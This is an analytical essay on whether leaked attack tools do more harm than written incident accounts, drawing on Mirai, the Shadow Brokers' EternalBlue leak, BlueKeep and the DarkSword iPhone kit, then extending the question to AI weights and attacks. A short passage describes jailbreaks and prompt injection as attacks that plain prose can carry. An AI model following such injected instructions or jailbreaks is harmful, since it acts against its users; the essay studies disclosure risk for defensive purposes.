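# Leaked attack tools and written incident accounts as information hazards, from malware to AI

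## What can become public after an incident, and how it can cause harm

Two kinds of material can become public after a computer security incident. The first is an *attack artifact*, the program that did the damage, which works as an attack, or as the main component of one, once somebody copies it. Sometimes it is released as source code that anyone can download and compile. This happened with Mirai, malware that takes over poorly secured internet devices. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers also published a collection of intrusion tools. The second is an *incident account*, a prose description of how a break-in happened. The victim, an investigator or a journalist may write it, and it may run from one paragraph to eighty pages.

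People who handle material from incidents generally guard the artifact, such as an attack tool, more closely than the written account, because releasing the artifact seems more harmful. It is less clear how much more harmful it is, or whether the same difference holds for AI, where the artifact might be a stolen model and the account a developer's summary of how its model misbehaved.

### Basic terms

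A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's security policy forbids. Vulnerabilities include configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems as well as programming errors, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. Publicly listed vulnerabilities have CVE numbers so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name. An *exploit* is code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. *Malware* is software that adversaries use to compromise a system, and it may or may not contain an exploit. A *patch* is a software update that removes a vulnerability, but only from machines whose owners install it.

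*Zero-day* is a looser term. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a *zero day attack* as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. Security people also use *zero-day* for the vulnerability itself, if no fix exists when someone first uses or reveals it. This second sense matters more for publication, because defenders then have no fix to install.

*Model weights* are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights for download, which makes the model *open-weight*. Others keep the weights secret and sell access, so they can still refuse requests and cut off users.

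### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of those forms are relevant to security incidents.

A *data hazard* comes from specific, detailed content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In computer security, a counterpart is a working program. In May 2011 the French programmer Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows machine. People could use it without understanding Windows as well as he did. Delpy had told Microsoft about the weakness before the release, and Microsoft had replied that an attacker would first need to compromise the machine. By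 September intruders had used the technique against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites.

An *idea hazard* needs no such detail. Bostrom wrote that the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". In 2008, the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found a similar hazard, a practical way to forge answers in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. He worked in secret with software vendors on a fix, which they released on July 8. He planned to hold back the method for another thirty days, but somebody leaked it after thirteen. The leaked text was taken down quickly, but others had already copied it, and the method was short enough to explain in a paragraph.

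An *attention hazard* arises when someone points at ideas or data that are already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm, so a pointer to the promising ones saves work. The DNS case was partly an attention hazard, since Dan Bernstein, who wrote a competing DNS program, had reported the underlying weakness in 1999 and the more popular programs had remained unfixed. Vulnerabilities with brand names are a more routine example. CERT/CC considers them no more dangerous technically than unbranded ones, but finds that the extra attention can force vendors to reorder their work. Attackers presumably see the same publicity.

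Artifacts are roughly what Bostrom calls data hazards, and accounts are roughly idea and attention hazards. These categories are not a ranking of harms, since Bostrom set out to catalogue hazards and left open how common or serious each one is. Whether an idea alone is enough to enable harm depends on who reads it. Silence is not always safe either, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

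### From finished tool to short summary

Most publications fall between source code and a paragraph of prose. Vulnerability reports alone range from a bare warning about a product to worked examples of an attack.

| What becomes public | What an attacker still has to do | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tool | Copy it, perhaps compile it, and choose targets | A specimen to study and to write detection rules against |
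| Proof of concept: code showing that a flaw is exploitable | Make it reliable on real systems and add a harmful purpose | A way to test whether a system is vulnerable and whether a fix works |
| Patch | Find the change that matters, infer the flaw, write an exploit, and reach machines without the patch | Removal of the flaw |
| Indicators of compromise: traces such as file fingerprints and network addresses | Nearly everything | A way to find past intrusions and block repeats |
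| Technical write-up | Write and test the code, with the method in hand | An understanding of what failed, and often enough to build a defence |
| Short summary | Find the flaw, work out the method and build the attack | A warning, with little to act on |

The rows are only roughly in order of danger. Earlier versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate vulnerabilities, included an official scale that applies to the upper rows, and CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* page preserves it. "Unproven" means that no exploit code exists or the method is theoretical. "Proof of concept" means that code exists but may need "substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker". "Functional" code works in most situations where the flaw is exploitable. The top grade, "high", covers self-spreading code such as a worm. It also covers flaws that can be exploited manually,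 without exploit code, if details of the technique are widely available, so published instructions can put a flaw in the same grade as a worm does.

The current version of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, counts "easy-to-use exploit code or exploitation instructions" among the things that bring in unskilled attackers. Yet its middle grade requires public proof-of-concept code, so a detailed write-up without code seems to leave a vulnerability at the lowest grade until someone reports an attack or a tool that makes attacks easier.

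A security patch helps attackers as well as defenders. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) examined the Firefox browser, whose developers put security fixes into a public code repository among many ordinary changes. An attacker who picks out the right change learns where the flaw is in the code, and sometimes what sort of input to try. A much weaker clue was available earlier. Because Firefox numbered its bug reports in sequence, an outsider could work out which ones were off limits and conclude that someone had reported a vulnerability, though that alone is of little use for building an exploit.

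Attackers respond to such publications. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, cites earlier research in which both disclosure and the release of a patch raised the frequency of attacks in the short run. But it also describes public exploit code and real attacks as only loosely linked. Many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked, and many attacks use unpublished code, so the number of published exploits is a poor measure of harm.

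Indicators of compromise are the easiest case to judge. Microsoft shares file fingerprints, malicious addresses and file names from known attacks with security companies so that their products can recognise an intrusion. A newcomer can build almost nothing from a list of fingerprints. The original intruder probably has the most to gain, by learning which traces to change.

Microsoft has also had to decide between sharing code and sharing prose. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can prepare defences before the patch comes out. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to breach more than 400 government agencies and corporations, and Microsoft investigated whether a partner in the programme had leaked the details. As Claims Journal (2025) reported, the company then stopped sending proof-of-concept code to partners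 in countries that require firms to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those partners now get "a more general written description". The cause of the suspected leak was not established, so the episode is weak evidence of what code does in the wrong hands, but it is better evidence of how a large vendor judges the risks of the two formats. Microsoft also cut the warning time. Partners in China had received at least 24 hours' notice, and Microsoft's current rules give this group six hours. The shorter notice suggests that Microsoft thinks written descriptions carry some risk too.

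Withholding attack code slows defenders as well as attackers. In limited disclosure, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes it, the publisher leaves out proof-of-concept code or other technical details to slow exploit development until a fix is in place. In full disclosure, the publisher releases everything at once, typically giving the vendor less than a day's notice, if any. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) sampled peer-reviewed papers on attacks against language-processing systems and found that 36% were in effect closed-source. Defenders must first rebuild those attacks from the text, and malicious readers may benefit from the delay.

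Short summaries come closest to being safe. Security agencies use the label TLP:CLEAR for documents that can circulate without limit. According to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the label is for information with "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". That standard still allows some risk, and CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give an adversary the advantage until there is one.

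### Conversion cost

The middle column of the table shows how much skill, time and money a reader needs to turn a publication into a working attack.

Suppose a flaw affects 100,000 office routers and 10,000 people would exploit it if they could. If someone posts a finished tool that takes an hour to copy and set up, perhaps 9,000 of those people can use it. If only a written account appears, and an expert needs three months to build the attack from it, perhaps 50 have the skill and 10 of those would spend the time. With these invented numbers, the tool produces 900 times as many attackers as the account.

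The gap widens if a patch exists, because owners fix routers while the experts are still working. If owners fix half of the remaining routers each month, people with the tool can attack nearly all 100,000 on the first day, but only 12,500 are still vulnerable when the ten experts finish their work.

The example also shows three ways the comparison could fail. The difficulty of conversion protects people only until one of the ten experts posts the finished code, after which everyone else could do the job in an hour. An AI system that cut the job from three months of expert work to a weekend for a hobbyist would move the second figure from 10 towards 9,000, even if what people publish stayed the same. And the number of attackers doesn't measure damage, since one of the ten might be a patient intelligence service that does more harm than the other 9,000 attackers combined.

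Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A strong intelligence service may well have found the flaw on its own, in which case neither the tool nor the account adds much to what it can do. Ready-made exploit code extends the zone to people with very little expertise, whom security people call "script kiddies". A written account helps a narrower group, those who can write an exploit but had not thought of this one. Even so, Shevlane and Dafoe expect that a publication without code will often prompt further work that makes the knowledge easier to use.

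### The claim and its three premises

The view that leaked tools are much worse than written accounts, in AI as in ordinary software, rests on three premises.

**A leaked tool gives an attack to people who could not have built it.** Case histories are the natural evidence for this, because they can show who picked up a leaked tool and what they could do before. Statistics on exploitation before and after code is published also help, if they account for the loose link between public code and actual attacks. The claim would look weak if leaked tools mostly went to groups that already had their own.

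**A written account leaves the hardest part of the work undone.** This premise is more open to doubt, since the scoring system's top grade already allows for attacks that need only instructions. Records of vulnerabilities that became public without code can show how often attacks followed and how soon. Experiments that give an AI system a written description and check whether it produces a working exploit directly test how much effort the conversion takes. They are the most likely to overturn the premise, because that effort may be falling.

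**On this view, leaked weights and attack code are the AI counterparts of malware, and written summaries of AI incidents are the counterparts of breach reports.** Shevlane and Dafoe similarly ordered what AI researchers can release, from basic insights through code and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. In their account, code matters most to less capable actors, since capable ones could rebuild it from the paper, and weights matter most to those who cannot afford the training.

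However, they doubted that the norms of software security carry over to AI. Vendors can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the fix out automatically. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. If that is right, a publication about AI helps defenders less than the same publication about software would, which weakens every entry in the right-hand column of the table.

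The line between an attack tool and a written account may not hold for AI systems. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, which it then follows as if they came from its user. Both can consist of ordinary sentences, so an incident account that quotes one in full contains a working attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports its methods and success rates but withholds the exact prompts, reusable templates and code, and reserves the underlying evidence for auditors and trusted researchers. It withholds details based on whether they would materially increase what an attacker can do, whatever form they take.

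Three kinds of evidence are relevant to this premise: comparisons of leaked weights with leaked malware, the record of published attack prompts, and what people did after reading accounts of AI incidents. The last is the hardest to interpret, because an account with no known misuse may have been harmless or may have been misused without anyone noticing.

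## Case histories of leaked tools: Mirai and the Shadow Brokers

Testing whether a leaked tool lets people carry out attacks they could not have built themselves requires a case where someone was already counting attacks before the leak. Few such cases exist, and Mirai is the best measured. The Windows tools that the Shadow Brokers published in 2017 did far more damage, but nobody measured their use as well. Microsoft had patched the flaw the tools exploited a month before the leak, and that month allows a rough comparison with the period after it. A third tool, an iPhone attack kit called DarkSword, leaked in March 2026, and criminals were still using it in November.

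### Mirai before the release

Mirai spread by guessing passwords, which required no clever exploit. An infected device, typically a home router, security camera or video recorder, probed random internet addresses for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If a pair worked, it sent the address and login details to a server, and a second program logged in and installed Mirai. The new device then started scanning too. Whoever controlled the resulting network, or *botnet*, could launch a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack by ordering all the devices to send traffic to one target until it stopped responding.

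The fullest measurements come from *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017). The researchers monitored traffic to a block of 4.7 million internet addresses and recognised Mirai's probes by a quirk in how the program numbered them. They saw the first scan on August 1, 2016. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices within 20 hours, and in September it had between 200,000 and 300,000. On September 21 its operators hit security journalist Brian Krebs's blog with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on that site.

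MalwareMustDie, a volunteer group of malware analysts, had already published a written description of Mirai at the end of August. The industry largely ignored the first reports, according to SecurityWeek's *Mirai Increasingly Used for DDoS Attacks After Source Code Leak*. The method was simple enough to learn from prose, since it consisted of logging in with the factory password on one device after another. Even so, Antonakakis and colleagues date the rival Mirai botnets to after the release of the code. Between August 7 and September 30, people uploaded 24 different copies of the program to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, and the researchers treat the changes between them as the original botnet maturing.

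For a month, then, a public account was available and, as far as anyone has shown, nobody copied the attack. It wouldn't be fair to give this much weight, though.

A month is short, and few people seem to have read the analysis. Anyone who wanted such a botnet could also use BASHLITE, an older tool that broke into the same kinds of device in the same way. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) dates the leak of its source code to 2014. A criminal with BASHLITE had little reason to rebuild Mirai from a description.

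### The release and what changed

On September 30, a user called Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on Hackforums, an English-language hacking forum. "I made my money, there's lots of eyes looking at IOT now," Anna-senpai wrote, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2016). Anna-senpai also complained that the botnet had shrunk from 380,000 devices to about 300,000 because internet providers were cleaning up infected devices. Krebs doubted that Anna-senpai released the code out of generosity. He wrote that malware authors often publish their code when investigators get close, so that they are not the only people who have it. Paras Jha, one of three young Americans who pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, admitted to much the same motive.

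| Measure | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Infected devices, by Level 3's count | 213,000 | 493,000 about two weeks later |
| Infected devices scanning at one time, by Antonakakis and colleagues' count | 200,000 to 300,000 | A brief peak of 600,000 in late November, then about 100,000 by late February 2017 |
| Separate groups of control servers | One known botnet | 33 by late February |
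| Attacks | No comparable count | 15,194 between September 27 and February 28 |

The first two rows don't agree well. Level 3, a telecommunications company, counted devices that were in contact with Mirai control servers. According to Pindrop, it attributed the extra 280,000 to several new botnets. It also warned that its view of the servers was incomplete, as Threatpost noted. A company that finds more servers will count more devices even if the number of infections stays the same. Antonakakis and colleagues counted devices that were scanning at the start of each hour, which avoids counting a device twice when its address changes. They found no lasting doubling in the number of infected devices. The late peak came when one group added an exploit for home routers, and it faded after Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had lost service, patched its equipment.

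The number of botnets grew without a matching growth in bots, probably because the supply of badly secured devices was limited. Mirai shut out rival malware on any device it took over, so a new operator often gained a camera only when another operator lost it. Operators also attacked each other directly. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control server addresses in the study. A commenter on Krebs's article had guessed that so many people would compete for these devices that no single one could assemble a record-breaking attack.

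The release clearly multiplied the number of people with a working botnet. The best evidence that they needed little skill is the group labeled cluster 6 in the study. Its copies of Mirai showed no sign of development over time, yet its botnet slightly outgrew the original by one measure of size. Another group changed its code quickly and still ranked only 19th of 33. On October 21, three weeks after the release, cluster 6 attacked Dyn, a company that runs part of the internet's address system, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attackers were probably targeting PlayStation's servers, which relied on Dyn. The study did not identify the people behind cluster 6, so they may have been better programmers than their code suggests.

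Some of the new users were skilled. Cluster 2 added the router exploit and launched 616 attacks on Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker for hire, later admitted attacking Lonestar on behalf of somebody at a competitor. The leak saved him work, but he was able to improve the code he downloaded.

The attack total in the table can't show whether attacks increased after the code's release, because Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, began recording commands from Mirai's control servers only three days before it. The largest measured attack on Krebs came before anyone outside the original group had the code.

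### Ten years of descendants

Joven counted 13,281 samples of malware for internet-connected devices in 2016, 33,918 in 2017 and 80,853 in 2018. Mirai's share rose from about 3% to 49%, then fell to 31%, so there were roughly 400 Mirai samples in 2016 and 25,000 in 2018. Samples are files, and one operator can produce hundreds of them, but the number of Mirai samples kept growing for two years after its original creators had stopped.

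Mirai's code is still in use. In May 2025 attackers hit Krebs's blog again, with 6.3 terabits per second, ten times the 2016 figure. They used Aisuru, a botnet built on the leaked code. By the end of 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from such floods, had measured an attack of 31.4 terabits per second from Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf. It estimated that the two controlled between one and four million devices. In January 2026 the security firm Synthient estimated that Kimwolf alone, which mostly infects Android television boxes, controlled more than two million devices. Smaller operators were still trying to install ordinary Mirai variants on cameras and routers in 2026.

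It is hard to say how much of this to blame on a forum post from 2016. Home connections are faster now, there are far more devices, and Aisuru's operators find new flaws themselves. People with those skills could presumably have written a scanner and a flood program without Mirai. It is safer to conclude that publication made the code permanent, since police caught its authors within fifteen months but that didn't remove the copies.

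### The Shadow Brokers and the month between patch and leak

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016 with a batch of stolen attack tools. Researchers traced these to the Equation Group, their name for a team widely believed to belong to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers advertised Windows tools for sale. On March 14 Microsoft released MS17-010, a patch for several flaws in SMB, the protocol Windows machines use to share files. The *Washington Post* later reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers put the Windows tools online for anyone to download.

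The two that matter most here are EternalBlue and DoublePulsar. EternalBlue exploited one of the SMB flaws to let an attacker run code on an unpatched machine over the network, without a password or any mistake by the machine's user. DoublePulsar was a *backdoor*, a small hidden program that EternalBlue could install and that then loaded whatever the attacker wanted to run. The release also included a framework that prompted the attacker for a target and settings, so the tools came with something close to an operating manual.

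For the 31 days between the patch and the leak, anyone could read that SMB had critical flaws, and a skilled reader could find them by comparing the old and new Windows files. No working public exploit or mass attack is known from that month. Within a week of the leak, different internet scans found DoublePulsar on anywhere from about 30,000 to more than 100,000 machines, though Microsoft doubted the higher figures. By early May at the latest, criminals were using the two tools to install Adylkuzz, a program that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

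WannaCry followed on May 12, four weeks after the leak. It was *ransomware*, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, and it used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine by itself. Europol reported more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that the health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The attack slowed the same day because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the program checked before it ran.

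WannaCry's earlier versions are better evidence of the leak's effect than the timing of the attack. Symantec, the security company, found that WannaCry's makers had used an almost identical version in February, March and April, which spread through stolen passwords instead of EternalBlue. It infected about a hundred computers at one organisation in February, and the later attacks reached only a handful more. After the same people added the leaked exploit, the program reached hundreds of thousands of machines. Symantec tied the attacks to Lazarus, a group that the US government links to North Korea. Even these competent, state-backed programmers seem to have lacked an exploit like EternalBlue until it was leaked.

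This comparison avoids a weakness of the calendar comparison, which is that somebody working from the March 14 patch might have finished their own exploit by May even without the leak. BlueKeep, a 2019 Windows flaw that had a patch but no leaked NSA tool, lets us examine that possibility over a longer period.

NotPetya, which struck on June 27, is a less clear case. According to the US and British governments, Russian military hackers slipped it into an update for Ukrainian accounting software. It spread from there into multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, and made their data unrecoverable. A White House estimate put the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance, but it also used code based on Mimikatz, another published tool, to steal passwords from memory, which let it enter patched machines. Without the NSA's exploits,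 it would still have done a great deal of harm, partly through the code based on Mimikatz, so this supports the case against the Shadow Brokers' release more than the case for publishing tools in general.

### How much the leak itself caused

In *Buckeye* (2019), Symantec reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group of that name had used a variant of the DoublePulsar backdoor since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. The group delivered it with its own exploit tool, which used one of the flaws that Microsoft later fixed in MS17-010. Symantec's best guess was that Buckeye had captured the network traffic from an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tools from it. If so, attackers can also leak a tool by using it against a capable opponent.

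Buckeye had this ability for a year, though, and Symantec found only a small number of victims, in places such as Hong Kong, Belgium and Vietnam. A group with a secret exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, since every use might expose it. Publication removes that reason, because the exploit is no longer secret and loses value every week as owners install the patch. An attacker then does best to use it widely and soon. This is an inference from how the two periods differ, but if it is right, a leak can increase the harm done even by groups that already had the tool.

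The victims' poor maintenance was the other large cause. The leaks let more people attack, but how far the attacks got depended on the state of the machines. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install a patch before the attack, and the National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation was running Windows machines that were unpatched or too old for support. Mirai likewise depended on passwords that nobody had changed.

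A harder problem is that people study Mirai and EternalBlue because of what happened afterwards, so these cases show how bad a leak can be but are a poor guide to the average. The April 2017 release also contained EsteemAudit, an exploit for the remote desktop feature of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Microsoft no longer supported either system and did not issue a fix until June. Researchers warned of a second WannaCry, but it did not happen. Joven's list of earlier leaks includes Hydra in 2008 and Aidra in 2012, which few people outside the field have heard of. To estimate the harm of a typical leak, somebody would have to start with a list of leaks, including the uneventful ones, and trace what followed each.

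### DarkSword, 2026

People argued about the recent DarkSword leak before they knew its consequences. DarkSword chains six iPhone flaws to let an attacker take over a vulnerable phone as soon as its owner opens a web page. It works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), published on March 18, traced its use back to November 2025. One group had aimed it at people in Saudi Arabia, customers of a Turkish surveillance company had used it in Turkey and Malaysia, and a suspected Russian espionage group had planted it on Ukrainian websites. Google had told Apple about the flaws in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six by the release of iOS 26.3.

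Within a week, a copy was on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026) reported on March 24. A researcher at the security company Proofpoint told The Hacker News (2026) that the code came directly from one of the Russian group's infected websites.

Google published its account before the kit was uploaded, which makes it harder to treat accounts and artifacts as separate. The account included fragments of the kit's code and the name of the server that delivered it to Ukrainian visitors. Defenders needed those details to find infections, but a reader could also have used them to look for the rest of the kit. It is not known whether the person who uploaded the kit used Google's account or was already watching the same websites. But an attack that runs in a web browser has to send its code to the victim, so while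 the attack is live, knowing the right website can be nearly as useful as having the file.

That week, in CyberScoop's *DarkSword's GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*, Allan Liska of the intelligence company Recorded Future worried that the leak would "democratize" an ability that had mostly belonged to states. Adam Boynton of Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, thought the episode showed that Apple's security worked, since phones with the latest software were safe. However, up to a quarter of all iPhones were still running the older iOS 18.

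The first known new user was another state group. Within days, Proofpoint saw TA446, which Western governments connect to Russian intelligence, sending emails that led to the leaked version. The group targeted a "much wider than usual" range of victims, including universities, law firms and financial companies. It is not known whether any of the attacks succeeded. Like WannaCry's makers, these government hackers had gained an ability they had not previously shown, so leaks can help state groups as well as amateurs.

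Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* (2026) reports that at least seven unrelated operators had the kit by summer. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed servers, found it on 27 hosts and 180 web addresses on July 30. The operators had copied it closely. When Censys compared files from 100 web addresses in April, the parts that steal passwords and cloud data were identical wherever they appeared, while the parts that adjust to different iOS versions came in as many as 14 variants. The number of addresses overstates how widely the kit had spread, because Censys concluded that the April sample looked like a single operator working at scale, and 49 of the 100 addresses served none of the known attack files. Google had also identified several users before the leak, so an increase to seven or eight is smaller than it first appears.

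Criminals then improved the kit and found better ways to deliver it. Jungco (2026), in *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data*, described an October version that also accepts remote commands. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, connected more than 480 advertising domains to one operation that had been buying online advertisements since May to send people to DarkSword and an older kit, Coruna. Its members had written neither kit, but they were skilled at buying advertisements, hiding the pages behind them from inspection and keeping accounts of the stolen cryptocurrency. On November 16 a different attack served iPhone exploits through scripts on the websites of 178 organisations, exposing visitors to CNN and the BBC, among others, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026).

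That seems to support the first premise, since advertising fraudsters were using an attack that had belonged to spies six months earlier. iVerify, a phone security company with an interest in the subject, called the leak of the two kits a crucial factor in the spread of such attacks. Coruna's history is a reason to be cautious about attributing the spread to the leak. Roshan and Stein report that during 2025, before the DarkSword leak, Coruna passed from a surveillance company's customer to Russian spies and then to Chinese-speaking criminals, through what Google took to be a market in second-hand exploits. DarkSword might have reached the same buyers by the same route. The leak probably got it there sooner and made it free, but the evidence doesn't show how many months sooner. Counts of domains and websites also don't show how many phones the attackers took over.

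### What defenders gained

Each release also helped defenders. Antonakakis and colleagues used Mirai's source code to work out how the botnet operated, and they recognised more than a thousand later samples by text from that code. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) describes how to extract the passwords, settings and attack methods from a sample and use them to tell branches of the family apart. But defenders could do a good deal without the source code. Before the release, Akamai had used captured samples to work out how Mirai's control servers communicated.

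The Shadow Brokers' files let researchers write detection rules for tools that the NSA had reportedly used for years. Within days of the April release, the security company Countercept published a script that could detect DoublePulsar over the network, and soon added a way to remove it. The files also contained a script that NSA operators apparently used to check whether other governments' hackers were already on a machine. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, followed one of the script's entries to an espionage campaign that it named DarkUniverse and described in 2019. If the *Washington Post* was right about the warning, Microsoft learned of the SMB flaws only because of the theft.

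*Three lessons from DarkSword* (Pazukhin and Avraham, 2026) called the DarkSword leak a rare chance to study the complete source code of a professional iPhone attack. The leak also put pressure on Apple. The fixes had first shipped in 2025, but many people had stayed on iOS 18. On April 1, about a week after the leak, Apple offered its iOS 18.7.7 update to more devices so that phones with automatic updates would get the fixes (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to patch.

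These gains reached the public slowly. At the end of November, eight months after the leak, so many iPhones still lacked the fixes that WhatsApp decided to require updates. It began logging out people whose phones showed signs of compromise, and said that over the following weeks everyone on a vulnerable version would have to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). WhatsApp did not name the kit behind the attacks, though Coruna and DarkSword are the likely candidates.

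## Vulnerabilities described in public, with and without attack code

Microsoft patched the EternalBlue flaw only a month before the leak, which is too short a time to show how much a skilled reader can do with a patch alone. Attackers had longer with BlueKeep, which Microsoft described and patched in May 2019. Several companies wrote exploits for it but kept them private, and nobody released a working one to the public until September.

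### BlueKeep

BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708) was a flaw in Remote Desktop Services, which let people operate a Windows computer remotely. Anyone who could reach an unpatched machine over the network could run code on it without a password or any action by the user. Malware could therefore spread from machine to machine by itself, as WannaCry had done with EternalBlue. The flaw affected Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older versions. Microsoft released a patch on May 14 and wrote in the accompanying *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) that it was "highly likely" that attackers would write an exploit and build it into malware. It even issued fixes for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported.

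Skilled people quickly wrote exploits for BlueKeep. About two weeks after the patch, Microsoft's *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019) said the company was confident that an exploit existed and cited reports that nearly a million computers connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable. It conceded that the vulnerability might never turn up in malware, "But that's not the way to bet." TechTarget's *First BlueKeep attacks in the wild may be dark portents* reports that McAfee, Kaspersky and the exploit dealer Zerodium all developed proofs of concept and didn't release them.

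Public descriptions became more detailed over the summer. On July 20 Yang Jiewei, an engineer at the Chinese company Tencent, gave a talk in Beijing on how to get from the patch to running code on a target, and an anonymous user then posted the slides on GitHub. TechTarget's *Slide deck brings BlueKeep exploit closer to the wild* reported that Marcus Hutchins, who had slowed WannaCry, expected widespread attacks soon. Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who named BlueKeep, expected a public exploit to take "a little while" because readers still had to piece the information together. By the end of July the security company Immunity was selling a testing tool that included a working exploit.

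On September 6 the security company Rapid7 released the first free exploit as a module for Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks that security teams use to test their own systems and criminals use to attack other people's. Rapid7 had received the original code from a contributor "earlier this summer", according to its *Initial exploit PR for BlueKeep* (2019), and volunteers had been testing and extending it since. The module handled only some of the affected Windows versions, according to Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019). The user also had to specify details of the target by hand, and a wrong choice crashed the machine.

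The crashes made the module's use visible. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) reported that Remote Desktop crashes rose from 10 to 100 a day starting on September 6. Microsoft didn't establish who was causing them, and security teams testing the module on their own machines would have caused crashes too. The first confirmed attacks began on October 23, when Beaumont's *honeypots*, decoy machines set up to attract attackers, started to crash. In early November he, Hutchins and Microsoft traced those crashes to the Metasploit module. Where the exploit worked, the attackers installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, but no worm followed. Microsoft concluded that the same people had probably run a mining campaign in September by other means and added BlueKeep afterwards.

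This supports the case against leaked tools in two ways. First, nobody is known to have exploited BlueKeep on a large scale in the 115 days between the patch and the Metasploit module, even though the flaw was famous and a detailed method for exploiting it was online for about the last six weeks. WannaCry struck only 59 days after the flaw it used was patched, so the longer delay with BlueKeep makes it less likely that WannaCry's makers would have built their own exploit in time without the leak. Second, the cryptocurrency miners seem to fit the first premise's description, since they already had a criminal business and gained an attack when somebody gave one away.

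But BlueKeep also differed from EternalBlue in ways unrelated to publication. Tod Beardsley, Rapid7's director of research, told TechTarget that flaws in the core of Windows are notoriously hard to exploit reliably. EternalBlue was a finished tool from an intelligence agency, whereas the BlueKeep module repeatedly crashed its targets. Hutchins thought small attacks had probably gone unseen and that most criminals were afraid to be the first to attack on a large scale after so many official warnings. Releasing the code didn't produce a worm either, and an easier flaw might have led to one from the description alone. One case can't separate the effect of publishing code from the difficulty of the flaw, so it helps to compare many vulnerabilities.

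### How often code appears, and how often attacks follow

Most vulnerabilities never get public exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) followed 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found code for 3,164 of them in two common exploit repositories. It estimated that 4.1% of vulnerabilities have public code within a year. Among those that do, the median wait is two days and the mean is 91, because code usually arrives almost at once but takes many months in a minority of cases. BlueKeep was one of the slower cases, with a wait of nearly four months for free code.

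A larger study connects code to attacks. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Researchers at the Cyentia Institute combined lists of published exploits with patching records from nearly 500 organisations and detections from security sensors around the world. They found exploit code for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities and attacks on 3.7%, with 1.3% having both. The percentages are easier to compare as counts:

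| Out of 10,000 vulnerabilities | Attacked | No attack detected | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 with public exploit code | 130 | 520 | 20% |
| 9,350 without it | 240 | 9,110 | 2.6% |

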